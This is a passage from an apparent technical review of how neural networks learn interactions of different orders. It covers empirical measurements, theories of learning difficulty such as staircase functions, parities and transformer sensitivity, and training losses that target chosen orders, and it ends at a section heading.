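Wu and colleagues mainly studied graph networks, which take in a set of points, such as the atoms of a molecule or the particles of a physical system, and the links between them. The two they used were EGNN, which links each point to its eight nearest neighbours, and Molformer, which links every point to every other.

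The table gives the context sizes at which interactions were strongest, as a share of all atoms or particles. Wu and colleagues count the pair itself as part of the context, so their numbers are slightly higher than they would be under Deng and colleagues' definition.

| Prediction | Before training | EGNN after training |
|---|---|---|
| A property of small molecules (QM8 data) | up to 30% | 50–80% |
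| A property of small molecules (QM7 data) | up to 40% | 50–70% |
| Total energy of a system of particles | up to 60% | 70–90% |

For molecules, training moved interaction strength into the middle orders, where image networks are weakest. Wu and colleagues point out that this fits chemistry, since a molecule's properties often depend on groups of several atoms. For the particle systems, strength moved to high orders, and they note that these particles are packed so closely that each is likely to be influenced by all the others.

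The linking rule probably explains some of this. On the QM7 molecules, EGNN's curve peaked at nine atoms, the largest group that can be fully linked when each atom has eight neighbours. Wu and colleagues say that EGNN hardly learns orders far from the chosen number of neighbours. But the rule can't explain all of it, because Molformer has no such limit and its interactions also grew most at moderate sizes (40–60% of the atoms on QM8 and 30–50% on QM7).

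For two further tasks, the measure was instead how much the prediction for one particle changes when another is deleted. After training, this effect was strongest in small contexts for the forces on atoms, and in large contexts for particles moving under Newton's laws. The effect is not a pair interaction in the sense used so far, so these results are not another J^(m) curve.

The graph results show that a trained network can have strong middle-order interactions, but they don't explain why image networks differ, because Wu and colleagues changed the data, the type of network and the masking together. They deleted atoms instead of replacing them with an average, since an average of carbon and oxygen isn't any kind of atom. They also left out the empty context because a graph network can't process a graph with no points, so their curves lack the order-zero measurement where the image curves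 begin.

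## Measurements by set size: mostly low orders

Measured by set size, low-order interactions dominate for much of training, while middle orders become stronger later.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements. They looked for AND-OR interactions in four image networks, a 3D shape classifier, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi). The language models predicted the next word in 100 sentences on subjects such as monetary policy and public health.

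### A short list of effects

Each input had nine or ten variables, which allows 1,024 or 2,048 effects. Zhang and colleagues called an effect salient if it was larger than the 2% tolerance they used for fitting. Inputs averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient effects, depending on the model. Larger language models had about as many salient effects as smaller ones.

The 100 largest effects reproduced all 1,024 scores for ten variables with an R² of about 0.997, which is real compression. But R² is not very sensitive to high-order effects. An AND effect of order eight contributes to only 4 of the 1,024 scores, so dropping it barely changes R². An OR effect of order eight contributes to all but 4, so a constant can replace it, and Zhang and colleagues add a constant to the shortened list.

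The setup also makes short lists of interactions more likely, because it uses only ten preselected variables and a fit that rewards sparsity. The finding that ten chosen parts of an input combine in few ways may not hold for a photograph cut into hundreds of patches. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where the top 3% or 5% of interactions together nearly match the output on every masked input.

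Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the short lists. It requires that the network's average score rise as more variables become visible, and that it rise smoothly. A network that computed the parity of ten features would fail both conditions, because with "off" as the baseline its score flips between 0 and 1 each time another feature is unmasked. They found that most inputs to real networks meet the conditions. An earlier proof from the same group also assumed that the network has no highly complex interactions, which the new one does not need.

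The new bound still requires measuring how much positive and negative effects of the same order cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that they cancel a great deal. When the team added up the signed effects within each order, an average of 38% of the total absolute effect remained in language models and 25% in image networks.

### Which orders carry over to another network

Zhang and colleagues tested whether different networks rely on the same interactions by comparing Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Both models in a pair had to predict the same next word from the same text. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign in both. The models shared first- and second-order interactions the most. Interactions of orders eight to ten were too rare for a firm conclusion.

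In another experiment, they split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half and trained a separate VGG-16 on each half. More than 70% of the first-order effect in one network was also present in the other, but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect was. Positive effects carried over more often than negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%). They conclude that low-order interactions generalise better, meaning these interactions are more likely to reflect patterns that hold for new images.

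Chance probably explains some of this decline with order. Ten variables form only 10 sets of order one but 210 sets of order six. If each network had eight salient first-order effects and twenty salient sixth-order effects, chosen at random, about 80% of the first-order sets would match but only about 10% of the sixth-order ones, ignoring their signs. By that standard, an overlap of 32.75% at order six is quite high. Comparing two networks trained on the same half from different random starting weights would show how much of the mismatch comes from the images.

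Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a more convincing test in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*. They gave 0.17% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising something particular to each image. The networks used interactions of much higher order for these images than for correctly labelled ones, which suggests that memorising an exception takes combinations of more parts.

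### Two phases of training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tracked interactions during training in image networks, two small versions of the language model BERT, and a network for 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at middle orders. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions weakened until almost only low-order ones were left. In the second phase, the network gradually gained interactions of increasingly high order. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found the same two phases in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. After 8 epochs, its interactions were mainly of orders one and two.

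The middle-order peak before training arises mostly because there are more sets of middle order. These studies add up the strength of all the sets of each order, and ten variables form 10 sets of order one, 252 of order five and 1 of order ten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the totals peak at order five if every set has a random effect of the same typical size. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that random noise in the scores doubles the variance of a dividend with each additional variable, which would move the peak to order six.

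Because totals favour the middle orders, the dominance of low orders after the first phase is more impressive than it looks. But "shrank" may overstate what happened to the other orders. Ren, Zhang and colleagues count only effects larger than 3% of the average difference between the scores for the complete and fully masked inputs. That difference grows as the network learns, so if they recalculate the threshold at each epoch, a random effect of constant size will eventually fall below it and disappear from the curve. They also plot each order's strength relative to the average over all orders, so the low orders' relative strength can rise without any other order weakening.

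Zhang, Lin and colleagues associate the second phase with overfitting, in which a network's results improve faster on its training data than on new data. In their experiments, the gap between the two began to widen at about the time higher orders began to grow. This match in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the widening gap to mark the start of the second phase. They also say that accuracy on test data kept rising after that point, so the network was still learning useful things.

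To find the interactions that a network gains while it overfits, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) subtracts the earlier distribution over orders from the later one. The gains are concentrated at middle orders. Random effects would have the same distribution, so this is consistent with much of the gain being noise.

### Changing orders and a stable context curve

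These results seem to conflict with an earlier finding by Deng and colleagues. In 2021, they reported that the curve by context size kept its U shape throughout the training of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, so it stayed low at the middle orders. The curve by set size instead loses its middle orders and then regains them.

The two curves respond differently to the same effect. As explained earlier, an AND effect of many variables adds little to a pair's interaction until the context is nearly complete. An OR effect of many variables contributes mainly when few other variables are visible. Suppose it has five variables, including the pair being measured. If any of the other three is visible, the effect is already present, and restoring the pair adds nothing. The pair therefore interacts only when all three are masked, which is rare unless the context is nearly empty. The table gives the average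 size of the pair's interaction for an effect of size 1 in an input with many variables.

| Other variables visible | AND or OR of two | AND of five | OR of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.73 | 0.001 |

A network with AND and OR effects that each involve several variables can therefore have a U-shaped curve by context size, even if most of its effects are middle-order by set size. When such effects grow during the second phase, they can raise both ends of the curve and leave the dip in place.

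Random scores would give the same two shapes, a context curve with a deep dip and totals by set size that peak in the middle. If every masked version of a ten-variable input had an independent random score, averaging over the 70 contexts of size 4 would reduce a pair's interaction to about 12% of its size at order zero. Real networks give similar scores to similar inputs, so the dip would be shallower. Still, this averaging may be why untrained networks already have a U-shaped curve.

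The end of the first phase is harder to reconcile. If a network had only first- and second-order effects left, its context curve would be flat, as in the second column of the table. A U shape at that point means some effects of three or more variables remain. The two sets of studies used different networks and input variables, so they may not conflict. Researchers could settle this by calculating both curves from the same 1,024 scores at each epoch.

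### Language models with long inputs

All the set-size results above come from one research group or from its method, and they cover inputs with about ten variables. Kang and colleagues, at Berkeley, used SPEX to estimate interactions in much longer texts. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions about paragraphs (DROP) and about several encyclopedia articles at once (HotpotQA). The table gives the number of terms that SPEX found in the product expansion and how well those terms predicted the output on randomly masked inputs.

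| Text | Length | Terms found | R² of SPEX | R² of the best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

A list of 82 terms is short for a review of more than a thousand words. But the lists get shorter as the fit gets worse, so SPEX may miss many terms in long texts. The additive method, which gives each word a separate effect, accounts for most of what SPEX explains.

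The low orders in these lists are weak evidence against high-order interactions, partly because of the limit on SPEX's search mentioned earlier. SPEX's random masks also hide about half the words, so an AND effect of ten words contributes to only one masked input in 1,024 and has almost no influence on R².

Some fairly complex interactions do appear. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley" that pushed the model towards that answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual version of the problem.

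*ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many runs. It fits a set of decision trees to the language model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms were enough for film reviews and for matching images to captions. Removing one variable from a large term gave another term on the list more than 80% of the time on average. This supports the idea that models build high-order interactions on top of low-order ones, although the arithmetic of the product expansion noted earlier explains part of the pattern. The trees do less well without this structure, and they fitted poorly in a test on an artificial function made of ten random products of five variables each.

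*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that calculates the interactions directly from the trees. ProxySPEX first discards the smallest product terms, keeping enough to account for 95% of the total squared size of all the terms. ProxySHAP avoids the error from that step, but its results still depend on how well the trees imitate the model.

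*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which also finds few salient interactions in language models, recommends methods like these for scaling up. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations on HotpotQA, because the annotators marked the relevant text as a flat list and didn't record how its parts combine.

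### Learning simple statistics first

Other researchers have studied the related question of which patterns in the data a network learns first. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks first learn what is essentially a linear classifier, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps. The paper left open what the right measure of complexity is.

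In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti and colleagues order the statistics of the data by how many input values each one combines. The average brightness of a pixel has order one, and the covariance of two pixels, which measures how they vary together, has order two. They argue that a network first uses the averages of each class, then the covariances, and only later the higher-order statistics.

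This is a third meaning of "order", and it doesn't translate directly into the order of an interaction. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the simplest case, a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Training first sets the weights from the difference between the class averages, then adjusts them for the covariances, and finally uses higher-order statistics. The total is still a weighted sum throughout, so by set size it never has an interaction of order two or more, even when the weights depend on higher-order statistics.

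Belrose and colleagues tested the idea on larger networks in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They made artificial data that matched the real data in its low-order statistics but was otherwise as random as possible. Networks did well on this data early in training but lost the ability later. The researchers also edited images of one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks assigned the edited images to the second class. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the statistics directly and the networks' answers changed as a result.

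*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) trained a two-layer network on artificial data whose two classes differed in their averages, covariances and higher-order statistics. The network learned these differences in that order, and its test error did not improve for long periods in between.

The closest match to set-size order comes from Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made copies of a text dataset that kept only the interactions between words up to a chosen order, and used them to show that transformers learn interactions of increasing order as training proceeds. The error on low-order interactions stopped falling while the network kept learning high-order ones.

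This supports the Shanghai group's finding that orders rise, but suggests a different interpretation. Real language has patterns that involve many words, so a model that gains high-order interactions may be learning those patterns and not just memorising its training text.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites further evidence from language models, which early in training develop a part that predicts each word from the one before it. But it also offers a simpler explanation for all these results. Networks may learn frequent patterns first, and low-order patterns may happen to be more frequent. If so, the order of learning reflects the data as much as the networks, and a dataset with common high-order patterns and rare low-order ones could reverse it.

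The training method also affects how strongly a network is biased toward simple patterns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that can change slightly without much increase in error. In transformers, sharpness-aware minimization produces a weaker bias, and the paper credits this for its better results on new data. The paper measures simplicity by how evenly a network learns different patterns of covariance, not by the number of features in an interaction. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a stronger bias toward simple patterns always makes a network generalise better.

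## Mathematical explanations of why some orders are harder to learn

Deng and colleagues explain why deep networks learn interactions with mid-sized contexts poorly, using a theorem that splits a single training step into parts by context size. Other theorems concern the number of variables in a set or product, and most of them imply a different relationship between order and difficulty.

### The learning-strength theorem

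The proof starts from the sum described earlier, in which the score for the complete input equals the separate effects of the variables plus every I^(m)(i,j) times a weight. Because the score is a sum, the chain rule makes each training step a sum too. The term for one pair and one context size is the product of the step size, the error signal, the weight (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)), and the gradient of I^(m)(i,j), which lists how fast I^(m)(i,j) changes as each of the network's weights changes.

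Since I^(m)(i,j) is an average over C(n−2,m) contexts, its gradient is an average of that many gradients, one for each context. Deng and colleagues assume that these gradients average zero, have equal variance, and are independent of each other. The average of k such gradients is typically 1/√k times as large as a single one. So the typical size of the part for context size m, which they call the learning strength, is proportional to

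(n − m − 1)/√C(n−2,m)

The number of contexts is largest when half of the other variables are visible, so the learning strength is low there. The table gives some learning strengths for 12 variables, the number of columns in the census data, relative to the strength at m = 0. The last column assumes that any two gradients for the same pair have a correlation of 0.1 instead of being independent.

| Other variables visible (m) | Contexts | Independent gradients | Correlation of 0.1 |
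|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

In their 2025 version, Deng and colleagues call the number of contexts the "contextual variability" and explain the result intuitively. Half of a photograph of a bird might contain the tail, part of the body, or mostly background. Each pulls the weights in a different direction, so the pulls largely cancel. Nearly empty contexts are much more like one another, as are nearly complete ones, so their pulls add up.

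### Problems with the assumptions

The most important assumption is independence, and it is unlikely to hold. Two random contexts that each contain half of an image's patches share about half of those patches, and the network processes both with the same weights. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly removes the dip, as the last column of the table shows. The learning strength then falls almost all the way to the right-hand end, because averaging can't cancel what the gradients have in common.

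Deng and colleagues checked the zero-mean assumption on ten images with a ResNet-18 in training on Tiny-ImageNet. They computed gradients for ten pairs of patches and 1,000 contexts, and projected the first layer's gradients onto their five main directions of variation. The averages were close to zero. But they pooled all the images and pairs, and the pooled average can be zero even if the average for each pair is not. In that case, averaging a pair's gradients over contexts would not cancel them out. One could test this with the same data by measuring how much a single pair's gradients shrink when averaged over its contexts.

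The check also shows that the variances aren't equal. After 40 epochs, the standard deviation along the main direction was 0.40 with 5% of the patches visible, 0.87 with half visible and 1.55 with 95% visible. Deng and colleagues consider these differences negligible because the number of contexts varies far more. If the gradients were independent, they would be right about the middle of the curve, where doubling a strength of 0.034 changes little. But the strength at the right-hand end would rise from 0.09 to about 0.35, which would bring the theorem closer to the measured curves.

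For images, the formula doesn't fit the measured curves when n is the real number of patches. With 196 patches, learning strength would fall to less than a hundred-millionth of its m = 0 value by m = 10, and to about 10⁻²⁹ in the middle, but the measured curves fall far more gently. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a much smaller number, n′, arguing that a network's internal features are redundant and have fewer effective dimensions than the image has patches. The theoretical curve then matches the measured one well, but this is weak evidence for the theorem because n′ is adjustable and a small n′ always gives a shallow U.

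Learning strength doesn't directly measure what a network learns. All the parts of a training step change the same weights, so the part for m = 0 also changes the network's interactions at m = 5. A small part for middle context sizes therefore doesn't by itself mean that middle-order interactions change little.

The formula doesn't depend on the data or the network's design, so it gives the same curve for photographs as for the radar images and molecules on which other researchers found strong middle orders. A theorem about training steps also can't explain why middle-order interactions are already weak in an untrained ResNet.

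### The averaging objection

Deng and colleagues call what happens to the gradients at middle context sizes "cancellation". Interactions can cancel in the same way, so I^(m) can be low even when there are strong interactions of opposite sign. This objection is an inference from the definitions, not a published finding.

Parity of three features, hidden among many irrelevant ones, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all three features are on in the input, and masking a feature turns it off. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is then −2 when feature 3 is masked, as it is for exclusive-or, and +2 when feature 3 is visible. The table gives the average of these values, which is I^(m), and the average of their absolute values.

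| Other features visible | I^(m)(1,2) | Average size of Δv(1,2,S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 |
| 10% | −1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2 |
| All | 2 | 2 |

The pair interacts equally strongly in every context, but J^(m), which uses the absolute value of I^(m), is high at both ends of the range of m and zero in the middle. A function built entirely on a three-way interaction would therefore show a complete representation bottleneck, but it would be wrong to say that it lacks interactions of moderate complexity.

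Real networks are less extreme, but the 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in them. They write that the effects of middle-order interactions "fluctuate strongly with the specific contextual composition". Such effects are present even if their average is small.

Cancellation can also produce a smooth curve. When a share p of the other patches is visible, two random contexts differ in about 2p(1 − p) of those patches, which is 9.5% when p is 5% or 95% and 50% when p is 50%. A pair's interaction is likely to be similar in similar contexts, so it cancels least when p is near 0% or 100% and most when p is near 50%.

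The sampling limits how deep such a dip can get. Averaging 100 contexts with random signs typically gives a value about a tenth of the average size of Δv, even if the true average is zero. This floor may partly explain why a small n′ fits better than the real number of patches.

Researchers could test the objection without running the network again. They already have the individual values of Δv(i,j,S), so they could take absolute values before averaging over contexts instead of after. If the middle of the curve were still low, networks would have weak interactions there. If the curve became flat, the bottleneck would mostly reflect changes of sign.

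The average I^(m) still enters the exact sum for the score of the complete input, so a low value means that middle-sized contexts contribute little to that sum on balance. The objection is only to the further conclusion that networks fail to encode these interactions.

### Noise and the size of a set

Liu and colleagues propose that a network learns an effect more easily if it is similar in all the examples of a class. They explain the preference for low orders by arguing that effects involving many variables vary more between examples.

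They first write each Harsanyi dividend as a sum of products, using a Taylor expansion. In the simplest product for a set S, each variable in S contributes one factor, equal to its distance from its baseline value divided by τ, the distance by which masking moves it. Without noise, every factor is 1. If each variable receives independent random noise with standard deviation σ, each factor still averages 1, but its average square becomes 1 + (σ/τ)². The factors are independent, so their average squares multiply. For a set of s variables, the variance of the product is

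(1 + (σ/τ)²)^s − 1

| Noise relative to masking distance (σ/τ) | Order 1 | Order 5 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 1,023 |

Liu and colleagues describe this growth in instability as exponential, but it is nearly proportional to the order when the noise is small. A tenth-order product becomes hundreds of times less stable than a first-order one only when the noise is comparable to the masking distance.

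The exact formula covers only the simplest product for each set. A complete dividend also contains products with higher powers, and Liu and colleagues give only a rough argument that its variance grows in the same way. They also acknowledge that independent noise is a crude model of real variation, such as an object rotating or changing shape. Assuming independence probably doesn't change the direction of the result. If the same noise affects every variable in the set, the variance grows even faster, roughly with the square of the order when the noise is small.

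They tested the claim on image networks and on plain networks trained on tabular data, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs. The variance of the dividends rose roughly exponentially with order. This agrees with the theorem, but independent errors in the scores could also explain it, since they would double a dividend's variance with each extra variable.

In measurements more closely related to learning, they found that low-order effects were more consistent across images within a class than high-order ones, and approached their final values earlier in training. The explanation requires both results, but neither shows that the inconsistency of high-order effects is what delays learning them.

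Liu and colleagues use the same idea to explain the older observation that networks fit ordinary images sooner than pure noise with arbitrary labels. On their account, a network can fit the noise only by memorising each image as a combination of many variables.

### Staircases of products

Learning theorists outside the Shanghai group have used the product expansion to study a cleaner version of the problem. They choose the function that a network has to learn, so they know its order exactly. The input has d features, each +1 or −1 at random, and the network has to find the few that determine the correct output.

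Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four features:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions have a highest order of four, but stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step takes about d steps to learn the longer function and about d³ steps to learn the single product. With 100 features (d = 100), and ignoring constant factors, the longer function takes about 100 steps and the single product about a million.

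The difference comes from how much a network can detect at the start of training. A single feature such as z₁ correlates directly with the output, so the network's weights for it grow immediately. Once the network has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes feature 2 easy to find, and each later term in the staircase does the same for the next feature. The single product's output is uncorrelated with any one, two or three of its features, so the network has no intermediate steps to learn and has to align with all four at once, using a signal that shrinks as d^(−3/2).

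*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the gradient at the start of training often contains enough information to identify the features of a parity, even though no single neuron can compute the parity.

Abbe and colleagues measure the difficulty by a function's leap, which is the largest number of new features that any one product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 2, because the second product adds two new features. They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, or d steps if L is 1.

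The table applies this to three functions whose highest order is six. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, can't benefit from the intermediate products.

| Function | Leap | Examples needed by a network | Examples needed by a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product of all six features | 6 | about d⁵ | at least about d⁶ |
| The product of three, plus the product of all six | 3 | about d² | at least about d⁶ |
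| A full staircase from one to six | 1 | about d | at least about d⁶ |

In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the sum of four products, which multiplied the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 features. The error fell in stages, separated by long plateaus, as the network learned one product after another. It eventually learned the product of 14 features because that product added only five features to the previous one.

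They prove a version of the conjecture for a two-layer network and a family of nested products, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. The proof also assumes that the two layers are trained separately and that the weights are limited in size. For inputs of +1 and −1, the full conjecture rests on experiments and on a matching lower bound of about d^L operations for any method that relies only on noisy averages of the data. The conjecture also allows for rare exceptions in which the coefficients take special values.

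If the theory carries over to real networks, order alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. A high-order product can be easy to learn if the data also contain lower-order products of the same features. This fits the observation behind ProxySPEX that large high-order terms in language models usually come with large terms for their subsets. The main reason for doubt is that the theory assumes independent features, whereas neighbouring patches of a photograph are strongly related.

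Researchers have since extended the idea. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) applies it to the sum of two standard artificial neurons. Each neuron alone has leap 1, but their sum has leap 2. Training first finds the direction midway between the two neurons, which gives a strong linear signal, and later separates them using a weaker quadratic signal. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies "hierarchical staircase functions". This class includes small-leap functions that meet some extra restrictions, including a limit on how many earlier products each new product can build on.

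### Parities with a hard middle

For a single product without intermediate steps, one result suggests that products of an intermediate number of features are hard to learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) explains that the known difficulty of learning a parity of k out of d features depends on how many such parities there are. With 50 features, there are 1,225 parities of two features, about 126 trillion of 25, and 1,225 of 48. The argument for difficulty therefore doesn't apply when k is close to 0 or to d.

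This resembles the theorem of Deng and colleagues, since both depend on a binomial coefficient that peaks in the middle. But here the coefficient counts the functions the network might have to learn, not the contexts in which an experimenter measures a pair.

How easily a network learns parities of nearly all the features depends on its starting weights. The paper proves that a two-layer network can learn them perfectly if its weights start with equal size and random signs. If the starting weights come from a bell curve, gradient descent with limited precision can't learn them. For the parity of all the features, adding a little bell-curve noise to the equal-sized weights doesn't hurt learning, but adding a lot prevents it.

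*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that networks whose size grows only in proportion to the number of features can represent every parity, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of capacity. The paper proves that, in a reasonable number of steps, gradient descent on the full data can't learn every function such networks can represent. This is a worst-case result, meaning that some hard function always exists but most functions may still be easy.

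### Sensitivity in transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use sensitivity to explain why some functions are harder to learn. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of features that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Averaged over all inputs of length n, sensitivity is n for parity, since every flip changes the answer, and 1 for a function that only reports the first feature. For a majority vote, it grows in proportion to √n.

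Average sensitivity equals the sum of each product's order times its squared weight, over all the products in the expansion. If the answer is always +1 or −1, the squared weights add up to 1, so the average sensitivity is the average order of the products, weighted by their squared weights.

A transformer has difficulty with highly sensitive functions because its attention mechanism takes weighted averages over the whole input. In a long input of n symbols, changing one symbol usually shifts such an average by only about 1/n. To make the answer change whenever any one symbol is flipped, the network has to magnify these differences. It can do so through layer normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by their spread and so magnifies differences when the spread is small. But then a slight change in the network's weights also changes the magnification, and with it the answer.

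Hahn and Rofin prove a lower bound on this fragility for very long inputs. If the answers are +1 or −1, the expected squared change in the output after a tiny random change in the weights is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a small term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity of the whole input, the bound is close to 1, so the solution is an isolated point that training is unlikely to find. For parity of three features in an input of 1,000, the ratio is 0.003, which agrees with experiments in which transformers learn such sparse parities well.

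Researchers trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 symbols and measured how much the output changed when they added small random noise to the weights. When the task was to compute parity, this fragility grew steadily with input length. When the task was to find the majority, the first symbol or the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely grew. In networks learning the parity of 25 symbols, the error dropped suddenly just as the fragility jumped.

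In another experiment, they trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 rows in the table of a random function of ten features. The networks filled in the remaining rows with a less sensitive function than the original, and the fewer rows they were trained on, the less sensitive that function was.

The difficulty disappears when the transformer can write down intermediate results. To compute parity, it can record after each symbol whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Each step is then an exclusive-or of two values, so a function of order n becomes a chain of second-order functions. The fragility stayed low even for inputs of about 300 symbols. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) uses this result to explain why step-by-step reasoning helps with parity, even though some transformers can in principle compute it without intermediate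 steps.

Which functions a transformer can represent, as opposed to learn, depends on its type of attention. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers can't compute parity if each attention head can attend to only one position. They can compute it if attention takes a weighted average over positions, as it does in real transformers.

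Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies only to networks that give a single answer, and only in the limit of very long inputs. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in most large language models each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The theorem describes how isolated the solutions are, but not the path that training takes.

### Weak middle or steady decline

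| Source | What order counts | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Other variables visible | Greatest in the middle |
| Liu and colleagues | Variables in a dividend | Rises steadily |
| Abbe and colleagues | Features in a product | Rises steadily for a product on its own, but not for a staircase |
| *Learning High-Degree Parities* | Features in a product | Greatest in the middle, with a high end that depends on the starting weights |
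| Hahn and Rofin | Features in a product | Rises steadily, relative to the length of the input |

The same function can be complex under one of these theories and simple under another. The "and" of ten features, discussed earlier, is a single dividend of order ten, so by Liu and colleagues' argument it should be among the least stable effects. But its leap is 1, because its product expansion includes every feature on its own, and its average sensitivity is about 0.02, because flipping a feature matters only when the other nine are all on. By both measures, it is simple. Results about products therefore don't necessarily apply to the AND-OR interactions that the Shanghai group measures.

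A steady decline with set size also doesn't explain the weak middle by context size, since two-variable effects alone give a flat context curve.

When order is the number of variables in an interaction, the measurements fit a steady rise in difficulty better than a pattern in which middle orders are hard and high orders are easy. Zhang and colleagues found very few interactions of orders eight to ten among ten variables, while middle-order interactions grew later in training. The parity results don't contradict this, because they show that high orders are easy to learn only from particular starting weights.

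## Training experiments that strengthen or suppress chosen orders

A network might have weak middle-order interactions because it can't represent them or because ordinary training doesn't favour them. To find out which, Deng and colleagues changed the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, to reward or penalise interactions at chosen context sizes.

### The two added losses

Both losses compare the network's outputs on two masked copies of an image. In one copy, a random set S₁ containing a share r₁ of the patches is visible. In the other, a larger set S₂ is visible, which includes all of S₁ and makes up a share r₂. For each class, the researchers calculate

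Δu = v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) × v(S₁)

If patches only had separate effects, these would cancel on average in Δu, because 70% of the patches carry 7/3 times as much evidence as 30% of them. Any class information left in Δu therefore comes from interactions. Deng and colleagues prove that the average Δu is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the I^(m)(i,j). The weight rises linearly from m = 0 to a peak near r₁n, then falls to zero near r₂n.

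With r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.7, orders below 0.3n still have about 43% of the total weight. In the 2025 version, Deng and colleagues say Δu contains only the interactions that appear as the context grows from r₁n to r₂n, which is more than the theorem proves. But in practice, the losses mainly changed the measured curve between r₁n and r₂n.

The encouraging loss is low when Δu alone is enough to identify the correct class. The suppressing loss is low when Δu gives every class the same probability. Researchers add one or both to the ordinary classification loss, which makes training take about three times as long.

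Deng and colleagues trained three kinds of network this way. The last column of the table follows from the formulas. "Lead" means the difference between two classes' scores.

| Network | Added loss | The added loss is low when |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order | Suppressing, r₁ = 0.7, r₂ = 1 | a random 70% of the patches gives 70% of the lead that the whole image gives |
| Middle-order | Encouraging, r₁ = 0.3, r₂ = 0.7 | the correct class's lead with 70% of the patches is more than 7/3 times its lead with 30% |
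| High-order | Suppressing, r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0.5 | a random half of the patches gives no more evidence for any class than a fully masked image |

The ratio r₂/r₁ is undefined when r₁ = 0, so v(S₂) − v(∅) is used instead. With this difference, the patches' separate effects no longer cancel, so the high-order recipe suppresses them too.

The measured curves changed as intended. Applying two encouraging losses at once, for 0.2n–0.4n and 0.6n–0.8n, even produced a curve with two peaks.

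### Test accuracy

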